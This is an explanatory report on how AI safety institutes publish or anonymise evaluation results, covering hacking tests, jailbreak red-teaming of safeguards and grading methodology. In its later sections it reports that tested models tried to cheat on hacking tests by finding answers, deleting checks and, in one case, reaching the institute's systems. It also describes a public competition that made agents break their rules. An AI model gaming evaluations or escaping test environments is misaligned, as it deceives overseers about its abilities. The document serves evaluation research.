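The parliamentary committee's requests in May 2024 concerned tests before release, but MPs could not judge whether AISI's private warnings influenced companies without knowing which companies it had warned and how they had responded.

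AISI could have reduced these drawbacks without putting names next to scores. It could have listed the five models and their version numbers without matching them to colours, which would have answered Tech.eu's question about whether it had tested the latest versions. However, a reader who knew the models well could have ruled out most of the 120 possible ways to match them to colours. AISI could also have kept each developer's colour the same from one exercise to the next, so that readers could see whether a developer's models improved.

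The colours may not have given the companies much protection. AISI published charts of each model's results on public tests, so an outsider could have run the leading chatbots on the same tests and looked for matching patterns of scores. Differences in scaffold and version would have made the match uncertain, but a model as distinctive as Green might have been fairly easy to identify.

### Face recognition tests

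The American government has named companies in another kind of AI test for more than two decades. NIST compares face recognition software, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Developers send NIST a compiled copy of their software. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have not seen, and publishes the error rates under each developer's name, which developers agree to when they enter.

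NIST has also named developers when the results could embarrass them. In December 2019 it published a study of 189 algorithms from 99 developers, all of them named. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

Naming developers works partly because NIST and the developers agree on what to measure. Face recognition software can match photographs of different people (a false match) or fail to match photographs of the same person (a false non-match). A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. NIST therefore sets all the software to the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and compares the false non-match rates. Every photograph also has a known right answer, so scoring needs no judgement.

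Chatbot safeguards involve a similar trade-off, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A fair ranking would compare how often models comply with harmful requests when they all refuse harmless ones at the same rate. The May 2024 safeguard results did not include the rate at which models refused harmless requests. Adding that rate is possible but would require some agreement on what counts as harmless.

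The developers' motives are harder to reproduce. A company selling face recognition software wants a high score because police forces and border agencies use the results to choose suppliers. For an AI developer, a high score on a test of hacking or knowledge of biological weapons is awkward because it may bring demands for stricter controls, so the developer could benefit from a test that understates what its model can do. The NIST study also had 99 developers, so it could lose one without much harm. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and any of them can damage the comparison by leaving it.

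Publishing a list of the companies that refuse to take part can put pressure on them. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described the mechanism in 1981. Suppose five companies have models that would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 for safety, and only the first publishes its score. Buyers who know that the other four refused will assume that each scores 65, the average of the four. The company with 80 then gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 60, so the company with 70 gains by publishing too. This continues until only the company with 50 has nothing to gain.

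Companies feel pressure to take part in a test only if buyers know it exists, notice who is absent and care about the result. Amazon did not submit its face recognition service to NIST's 2019 study, having said that a cloud service did not fit the test, and newspapers reported its absence. Naming the developers that refused access, as the MPs asked the government to do, would have put similar pressure on AI companies. Because AISI gave the models colour names and there was no list of refusals, a company could stay out of its tests without the public noticing.

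### Crash ratings

A manufacturer's consent matters less when the tester can buy the product. The US road-safety agency buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes star ratings for each model, so a manufacturer can't avoid a bad result by refusing to take part. A 1972 law required the government to give buyers crash-safety information, and since 2007 new cars have had to carry the ratings on their window stickers.

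Britain helped to start a similar programme, Euro NCAP, which published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the standards were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but Volvo's S40 did so within months. The Rover 100, an ageing British design, received one star for adult protection. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it at the end of the year. These cases suggest that named results can push companies to improve, but also show why a company would fear being at the bottom.

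AISI could have followed the same method in April 2024, because anyone could buy access to the five models. But it had no law like the American one, which would have required it to inform buyers and which it could have cited to any company that objected.

Testing chatbots also differs from testing cars. A car dealer hands over the whole car, but a chatbot usually stays on its developer's computers, and the developer can change it the day after the test or block a customer whose requests look like an attack. A tester can deal with this by recording the date and version. Publishing a weak crash rating helps buyers and is of little use to criminals, but publishing a weak safeguard rating could help both, so a tester can give the developer a few months' warning first.

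Road-safety agencies can buy cars from dealers and crash-test them only once the cars are on sale. They can wait that long because a dangerous car harms people one crash at a time and the manufacturer can recall it. Governments want to test the most capable AI models before release, since a model that helped someone build a weapon could do great harm in its first weeks. For those tests, AISI needed access to unreleased models, and in 2024 only the developers could decide whether to provide it.

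## Late 2024 to 2025: named reports on single launches, unnamed results for everyone else

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, since renamed CAISI) access to major new models for testing before and after their launch, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

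*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding, but OpenAI later reported more than a year of tests with the American institute. British access also still depends on voluntary agreements, even after the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from British testers (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

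The American agreements soon led to reports on named models. The two institutes published a joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model.

### Two launches, with rivals as reference models

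Each report covered one new model. Before the launch, the testers had access to the model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings. The public reports came out later, four weeks after Claude went on sale and 13 days after o1 did.

The two institutes ran different tests. Both began with a practice set of tasks, checked the results for anything holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before the full run. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors and reran the full set of tests. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

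To judge the new scores, the institutes also tested reference models. For Claude, these were its June 2024 predecessor and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. For o1, they were the same three models plus the upgraded Claude. Both reports therefore named a rival's products, but all the reference models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had signed the American agreements, and none came from Google, Meta or xAI.

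The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and the technical reports behind them, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on Claude and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on o1:

| Test | Upgraded Claude, November | Best reference model, November | o1, December | Best reference model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
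| US hacking test, 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking test, non-expert tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking test, apprentice tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US test of improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A model had ten attempts at each hacking task, and one success counted as solving it. AISI rated its own tasks by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security. On the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement and 100% means as much improvement as humans had achieved.

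These results were fairly reassuring for a government asking whether a launch adds much danger. Claude's largest lead over the best reference model was 12 points, on general reasoning, and o1 trailed at least one older model on five of the six tests. o1 led only on the American hacking test, where it solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the best reference models solved 14. o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved. It succeeded at one of those three on all ten attempts and at another only once.

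Even this lead is not conclusive. Compared with either of the best reference models, o1 solved all the same tasks and four more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would favor the same model about one time in eight. To help judge the result, the US institute also had experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the attempts and assess how difficult and realistic the tasks were. Few outside testers could consult people with that knowledge.

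AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model. The US institute used multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, and both models scored about as well as the reference models. Claude was worse than human experts at interpreting scientific figures, troubleshooting lab procedures and planning DNA cloning, but slightly better at analysing DNA and protein sequences when it could run code.

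Only the Claude report covered safeguards. Both institutes could usually get round Claude's safeguards, and NIST noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. The report gave no safeguard score for an OpenAI model, so readers could not tell whether Claude was better or worse protected than OpenAI's models. The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public version.

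### The same model, a month apart

Testers ran Claude on many of the same tests twice, as the subject in November and as a reference model in December, and its scores changed. In November it solved 36% of AISI's apprentice tasks. In December o1 also solved 36%, but Claude solved 46% when the testers ran it again for the o1 report. Comparing o1's result with Claude's November score would have shown a tie instead of a 10-point gap.

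Claude's score on the American hacking test also rose, from 32.5% to 35%. On the machine-learning test, Claude scored 57% in November, but the best reference model in December scored 49%, so either the testers left Claude out of that comparison or its score fell by at least eight points. The institutes may have changed their software between the two exercises, and in November they tested a pre-release version of Claude.

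Claude's ten-point rise on the apprentice tasks amounts to about one extra task. AISI counted 14 of these tasks in November and 13 in December, so each was worth more than seven points.

The o1 report also contains a mistake. Its summary gives o1 and Claude 46% each on the apprentice tasks, but its results section and NIST both give o1 36%. The lower figure is probably right. However, no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%, although five out of 14 does. Readers can notice this only because the institutes published the models' names, the scores and the number of tasks.

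### Why these reports could carry names

The institutes did not explain why they could name models that autumn when AISI had declined to do so in May. The most likely reason is that the developer of each new model had agreed to the test and expected a report. Anthropic announced the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) also mentions the institutes' tests but omits the results. The memoranda are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they included terms on publication.

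The other models were already on sale, and the institutes used them only as points of reference. Both reports carry the same warning, that the comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". There was a good technical reason for the warning, though it may also have been partly diplomatic.

The testers had tuned their software for the two versions of Claude. Suppose the new Claude scores 50% with that software and GPT-4o scores 40%. The gap might disappear with equal time spent tuning the software for GPT-4o. This errs on the side of caution if the question is whether the new Claude brings a dangerous new skill to the public, because the test is more likely to exaggerate Claude's lead than to miss it. But it would mislead a customer choosing between the two. The testers also gave every model the same number of attempts and messages, regardless of how much each cost to run,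 and a customer could spend the savings from a cheaper model on more attempts.

The o1 report shows that a company could tolerate an unflattering comparison. OpenAI's newest model did worse than a rival's older one on both of AISI's hacking scores, and the institutes named both models when they published this. But a low score on a dangerous skill probably did OpenAI little harm. Weak safeguards are more embarrassing, and only Anthropic had a named result for those, in a report on its own model.

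Reports of this kind depended on a launch and a willing developer, so they could not give the public a regular view of every company's models. Until the end of 2025, UK AISI had shared its test results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### More than 30 models in one report

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, a year after the o1 report. It drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models, but AISI wrote that its aim was to illustrate trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". In an appendix, AISI adds that it had not labelled any models or companies.

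Many of the charts have a line showing, at each date, the highest score of any model released up to then, so the line never falls. Suppose AISI tests four companies' models in one year, and they score 40% in January, 20% in March, 60% in July and 25% in September. The line starts at 40%, rises to 60% in July and stays there. The two weaker models don't affect it, so a reader can't see that half the models scored 25% or less.

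The line suits questions about what the most capable AI can do. A hacker can choose the strongest model available, so a government needs to know that model's score and can mostly ignore the rest. The line also shows how fast the strongest models are improving without showing which developer is ahead, which made it easier to publish.

Chance can push such a line upwards even when nothing has improved. Suppose AISI tests ten models that each have a true success rate of 50%, and each measured score is typically off by five points. The highest of the ten scores would average about 58%, and the line would climb towards it as AISI added models. Small steps on the line are therefore less trustworthy, but the overall increases in the report are much too large for chance to explain. On software tasks that would take a human at least an hour, for example, the success rate rose from under 5% in late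 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025.

The dates on the charts are also approximate. AISI plotted each model at its first release date, even though it had tested a later, improved checkpoint of some models released before 2025. Those models look better than they were at release, and AISI noted that this could make progress seem slower than it was.

In a few places AISI described the whole group of models as well as the leader. In mid-2024 one model outperformed human experts for the first time at troubleshooting lab experiments, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested could do so. A line tracking only the best score so far can't show the second fact, which matters for policy because someone who wants this kind of help can get it from any of the leading developers, so one company's decision to restrict its model would make little difference. AISI also compared open-weight models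 with closed ones as a group, and used outside data to estimate the gap at four to eight months.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared safeguards on individual systems without naming them. The best score so far would be the wrong measure, because the capable model with the weakest safeguards matters most.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In the main text, AISI uses the term for attacks on a single model, but the report's glossary defines it more loosely, as a technique that works "across a range of AI models or malicious requests".

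The best-known figures in the report concern two leading systems released six months apart, which AISI calls Model A and Model B. Its experts tried to get each one to answer requests about the misuse of biology. They succeeded after ten minutes with Model A and after more than seven hours with Model B, about 40 times as long. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

The two times are comparable because AISI tested both systems on the same type of request and measured how long an expert took to reach a high rate of compliance. AISI did not say whether one company made both systems. If one did, it had greatly improved its defences in half a year. Otherwise, one company's system may have been better protected all along, and the other's may still be easy to defeat.

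Two measurements are also not much evidence. The time it takes to find a weakness depends partly on luck. If it varied as much as the wait for a purely random event, two equally well-protected systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20, and AISI had many systems to choose its pair from. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the experts defeated Model A with a weakness that was already public but had to develop a new attack for Model B.

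AISI also reported that, for the same type of request, experts needed very different amounts of time to get past the defences of two recent models from different providers. Basic methods that anyone could find worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours. AISI thought the main reason was how much effort a company had put into its defences and which of its systems it had chosen to protect most.

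Protection also varied within a single system, and the same model could be much easier to defeat on requests unrelated to biology. Open-weight models were easy to defeat because anyone with a copy can remove their protections. A company could therefore have the strongest safeguards in the industry against one danger and ordinary ones against the rest, and its customers could not tell from the report.

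### A competition whose paper named the models

AISI also tested whether smarter models are harder to misuse. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The data came from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from AISI and several developers. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make AI agents break their rules, for example by getting a simulated medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models broke their rules in every type of scenario. The British and American institutes coordinated the judging, and AISI's experts settled disputed cases.

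Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but the published results name the models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, which Gray Swan and AISI published in July 2025, lists the eight companies whose models were tested and names individual models throughout. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. OpenAI's o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were among the most vulnerable to attacks that participants had first developed against other models.

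AISI had thus put its name to a public comparison of rival companies' safeguards five months before it published a report that anonymised some of the same data. This weakens the argument that naming a badly protected model helps criminals too much. But naming models was easier in the paper than in AISI's own tests, because a private company ran the competition, some of the developers had helped to pay for it, and the scenarios involved agents breaking a business's rules rather than biological weapons.

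Hiding the models' names until the end of the competition makes the comparison fairer. Participants who knew that they were attacking Claude could have started with methods known to work on it, or avoided it because of its reputation. The public loses nothing, because the organisers can reveal the names later. Gray Swan has since run a related competition with both institutes and the major developers, from late 2025 to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the company Reflection.

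The paper does not give a perfect ranking. Participants chose what to attack, and OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its failure rate. But because the models are named, readers can take these problems into account for each model and compare models that are similar in other respects. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks. The organisers found that attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on weaker ones, and that models from the same company tended to share weaknesses.

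The R² figure supports AISI's practical conclusion that nobody should count on a more capable model being safer, but it doesn't show that capability has no effect. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and the paper describes the link as "non-negligible", with more capable models somewhat harder to attack. If the figure covers the 19 models on which the organisers later tried the best attacks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.67. The evidence also comes from agents breaking rules, so it may not apply to the biology safeguards that AISI discusses in the same chapter.

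### How fast hacking ability doubled

The most widely repeated figure from the trends report was about hacking. AISI estimated how long each of its cyber tasks would take a human expert, then calculated the length of task that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, and AISI estimated that it was doubling roughly every eight months.

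AISI called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, listed the eight-month figure among the main findings without this qualification.

The estimate soon went out of date. In February 2026, AISI calculated internally that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months, and it published this figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The new estimate used a stricter standard, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, but the earlier estimate had been eight months on either standard.

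UK AISI put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes on the stricter standard. Starting from there, the best models would reach about 45 minutes after a year if that figure doubled every eight months, and about an hour and a half if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already exceeded both trends when AISI published the 4.7-month figure. AISI's trends report five months earlier had given no names, but this time it named both models. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

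AISI's tests had also become too easy to answer the question. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Such tests can't show whether a model could complete a 30-hour task. AISI got these results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which it kept low so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

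AISI listed other weaknesses in the 4.7-month estimate. It had timed human experts on only a little more than a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also fitted the trend to a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time and recalculated, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend before Mythos Preview did not depend on one company's unusually good model.

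AISI has reported faster progress since then. In December 2026 it said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest simulated network attack, which had taken five months to build, the first time it used the test (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*). It called the rate of progress since April "striking". Success on one test can't be converted into a doubling time, and AISI had not yet tried the test on other companies' models.

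### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can compare AISI's cyber trend with other groups' results. AISI calculated from METR's published data that the doubling time for software tasks since late 2024 was 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models' hacking ability with the help of ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus named the models it tested. The three estimates come from different tasks and groups of people, so AISI is unlikely to be badly wrong about the general pace.

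This agreement doesn't confirm AISI's individual scores. Most of AISI's tasks are private, and its trends report did not list the models, so nobody else can repeat the tests or find out which models are missing. Readers also can't tell from the charts whether AISI tested one company's models less often than another's, or received a weaker version of a model from one company.

A determined reader could probably identify some of the models, because AISI plotted them by release date and the launch dates of the leading models are public. A sudden step on a line a few days after a famous launch would be easy to interpret. Guessing is hardest for the models below the line, which the public knows least about.

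Readers outside AISI would also be unable to spot some errors in pooled charts. They could find the mistake in the o1 report because it named the model and gave a percentage that did not fit the number of tasks. A similar mistake in a pooled chart would move a line by a few points, and they would have nothing to compare it with.

The safeguard figures are the hardest to check because only AISI and perhaps the companies know which system's safeguards took ten minutes to break and which took seven hours. Outside testers therefore cannot repeat the attacks.

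## 2025 to 2026: what makes two models' scores comparable

Even if AISI had named every model in its trends report, outsiders would have needed to know how it ran the tests before trusting a ranking. Two models' scores are comparable only when the gap between them comes from the models and not from the tester's choices. In 2025 and 2026, AISI and its foreign counterparts measured how much several of those choices affect scores. The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which several institutes tested the same model, because differences too large to be chance must come from how they tested it.

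### Three joint exercises

The institutes belong to a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint exercises to improve their testing methods, not to rank models.

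In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then read one another's code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different methods to pick the final answer out of the text. After they fixed this, the model's score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%. Its score in Britain's test was 94.8%.

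The three institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the US asked it to reason step by step and spent more time improving the wording. The model scored 73.3 when Britain tested it, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. If Britain had tested one company's model and the US had tested an equally good model from a rival, the rival's would have looked more than nine points better. Readers could not have learned this from the British and American margins of error, 0.4 and 0.3 points, because they cover chance and not the tester's decisions.

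*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third and largest exercise, in 2025, tested agents. The American institute is not listed as a participant in either, although the third exercise used the institute's version of a hacking benchmark.

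*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which had two parts. Singapore led tests of whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Models A and B acted as agents, and models C and D graded them. Britain led hacking tests of two open-weight models, E and F, using 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU first ran a common set-up, then changed one setting at a time.

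### The scaffold

AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model for its hacking tests. It changed the command-line tool, added known attack patterns to the instructions and altered how the agent handled long tasks. According to AISI's trends report, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that AISI's unoptimised one used.

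The gap between o1 and Claude on the apprentice hacking tasks in December 2024 was also ten points, so two weeks of work on one model could create or erase a lead like those in the institutes' reports. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because AISI describes it as an improvement on its "development set". Testers normally use such a set for tuning, and a scaffold tuned on certain tasks tends to do better on those tasks than on new ones.

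AISI saw a larger effect on SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. In late 2024, outside developers' best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a minimal scaffold. Even the newest models in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. A company could therefore appear to lead its rivals because someone had built good software around its older model. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the test had become too easy to show the difference.

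In the joint exercise, some changes to the scaffold lowered success rates only slightly. When testers removed the agents' Python tool, the models ran Python from the command line, and when testers removed the command-line tools, the models ran commands from Python. But the effects differed between the two models. Without the command-line tools, Model E's success rate fell more than Model F's. Without the Python tool, Model E's token use on Intercode rose 13-fold and Model F's 120-fold. Under a tight token budget, Model F could have failed many more tasks without the Python tool.

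### The token budget

Testers limit an agent's tokens to keep tests affordable, and for years a higher limit rarely changed the result. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had been repeating itself, and more tokens did not help.

The newest models behave differently. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with much higher token limits, whose results AISI and Irregular, a security company, published in March 2026. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.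 At that rate, giving one company's model twice the budget would give it an advantage of more than five points.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, extended the study to software engineering, maths, academic questions and healthcare. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

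Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI compared the time each task would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

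Much of AISI's earlier work on the pace of progress used a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Raising it to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly two hours to 14. For one weaker recent model, the length rose from about 40 minutes to four hours. Comparing the weaker model's result at 50 million tokens with the best models' results at 2.5 million would therefore rank them in the wrong order. AISI's estimated trend in progress among models released in the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

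Raising the limit for every model at once is less likely to reverse a ranking. AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones on average, which widened the gap between them, and it did not report a change in their order. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

The ranking of two models can depend on the token limit. On Intercode, Model F solved what it could with fewer tokens, and its success rate was above 50% after 125,000 tokens. Model E needed more tokens but finished about 11 points ahead in one set of runs. A tester with a limit of 125,000 tokens would probably have ranked F first, and one with a limit of 2.5 million would have ranked E first. Each ranking would be correct for its limit, but a published score can reflect only one of them.

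A government can afford high token limits. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. However, companies charge different prices, so the same token budget can cost more for one model than another. Irregular has proposed comparing the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. A buyer or a criminal with limited funds might care more about that figure than about the success rate.

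### The version and its safeguards

Companies often keep a model's name while they continue to train it. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and, in three of ten, an attack on a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before. A comparison that used the older checkpoint would have understated what the company had built by then. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and whether it is fair to compare that with Mythos Preview's six also depends on which version of each model AISI had.

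Some comparisons mix released and unreleased models. In November 2025 AISI published tests of how reliably three Claude models followed their users' intentions. One of the three was a pre-release snapshot, which may have lacked skills or protections that Anthropic added later.

With open-weight models, the problem is often the company that runs the model for the tester. Providers can limit how much text a model can consider at once, or store its parameters with less precision to save money, and both can make the model less capable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers this risk. It advises testers to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

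Safeguards distort comparisons of skill because a refusal counts as a failure. Suppose two models could each solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks. One company supplies a version without safeguards, and the other supplies its public version, which refuses 15 of the 60. The models are equally skilled but score 60 and 45. The company that helped the testers more appears to have made the more dangerous model, which gives companies a reason to help testers less.

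Testers can catch some of these cases by reading the transcript of each attempt. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts and found that refusals and faulty tool use were behind some of the failures. Publishing a count of refusals beside each score would show readers how much of a gap between models' scores might come from safeguards.

### Leaked answers and cheating

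The network's guide recommends keeping a test's questions or answers private so that models don't learn the answers in training. AISI does this with most of its tasks. Outsiders then cannot check whether the tasks suit one company's model better than another's.

During the test, agents can also search for answers online, open a solution file that the testers left behind, or delete a check that their own program fails. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that every model it analyzed had tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

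Cheating rates varied between models, but more capable models did not cheat more often. This variation can distort a ranking if testers count dishonest successes. If one model cheats successfully on 10 of 100 tasks and its rival on two, the first gains an eight-point advantage that does not reflect hacking skill. Excluding those tasks is an imperfect fix because the model might have solved some of them honestly. Testers can avoid part of the problem by cutting off internet access, but this understates the ability of a model that would use the internet well in real life.

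### The grader

According to the network's guide, testers may have good reasons to prompt two models differently, but they should always grade the answers with the same criteria and the same grader. A shared grader can still bias the comparison if it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

AISI's *International joint testing exercise* measured how often language models disagreed with people about whether an agent had behaved safely. Model C disagreed in about 23% of cases and Model D in about 28%. Agents' long records of actions seem harder to grade than the written answers AISI tested in 2024, and even on those its grader agreed only moderately with human experts. In one case, a grader noted that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

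The graders were usually more lenient than people, and leniency helps the worse model more. According to the human graders, Model A behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and Model B in about 23%. If a grader wrongly passed 30% of the unsafe attempts, Model A's score would rise to 62% and Model B's to 46%, shrinking the gap from 23 points to 16. Model A would still score higher, but a smaller gap could easily disappear, and a grader that was lenient towards only one model could reverse the order.

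The graders were sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. Both were stricter than people on the Mandarin Chinese tasks. In Farsi, Model D was too lenient about fraud and too strict about leaks of sensitive information. South Korea's institute found that larger models generally behaved more safely than smaller ones, except that one large model did worse on the fraud tasks than its smaller version. The institute could not tell whether the large model was less safe or the grader had mislabelled its answers.

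Human annotators in the exercise also disagreed over whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name was harmful. After the second exercise, the organisers stopped showing annotators the automated grades alongside the answers, so that the grades would not influence their judgement. The network advises testers to check an automated grader against human marks on a representative sample. When testers are comparing models, that sample needs answers from every model, because they learn little about the grader's errors on one company's answers by checking it on another's.

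Scores also depend on the scoring rule. In the joint exercise's hacking tests, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did so on 39. A rule that counts any success in ten attempts would give full credit for all of these tasks, while an average would give only partial credit.

### Identical conditions or best effort

A tester who wants a fair comparison has to choose between using the same set-up for every model and trying to find the set-up in which each model performs best.

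Testing models under identical conditions shows how they perform in that particular set-up. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, and it works well for tracking progress over time or for a customer who will put the winning model into the same software. But it favours the developer whose model suits the set-up. In November 2024, for example, the testers ran OpenAI's models in a scaffold they had tuned for Claude.

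In the joint exercise, the same setting affected two models differently. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's results barely changed. This was probably because Model F, unlike Model E, also had limits on how many unlikely words it could consider, which made its choices less random than Model E's at the same temperature.

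That finding also contains a mistake. The closing summary in Seah and colleagues says that Model F lost accuracy at higher temperatures and Model E did not, but the analysis earlier in the report shows the opposite. AISI's own summary repeats the mistake. Someone probably swapped the two labels. Outside readers cannot easily check because the institutes did not name the models, which are open-weight and could otherwise be downloaded and tested.

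Faults in the test environment also affect models unequally. Missing files, broken services and similar problems appeared in 40% of Model F's failures but 13% of Model E's. These figures are rough because the testers found the problems with a keyword search. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". A more capable model might have worked around such problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to bad luck and how much to skill.

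Best-effort testing measures what each model could do for someone who knows how to use it. For a government worried about attackers, this is more useful than testing every model with a standard prompt, because an attacker will not stick to one. But the results depend on how long the testers try. Best-effort testing favours the developer whose models the testers know best, or the one that sends engineers to help. It can also favour the model tested last, since the testers have learned from the others.

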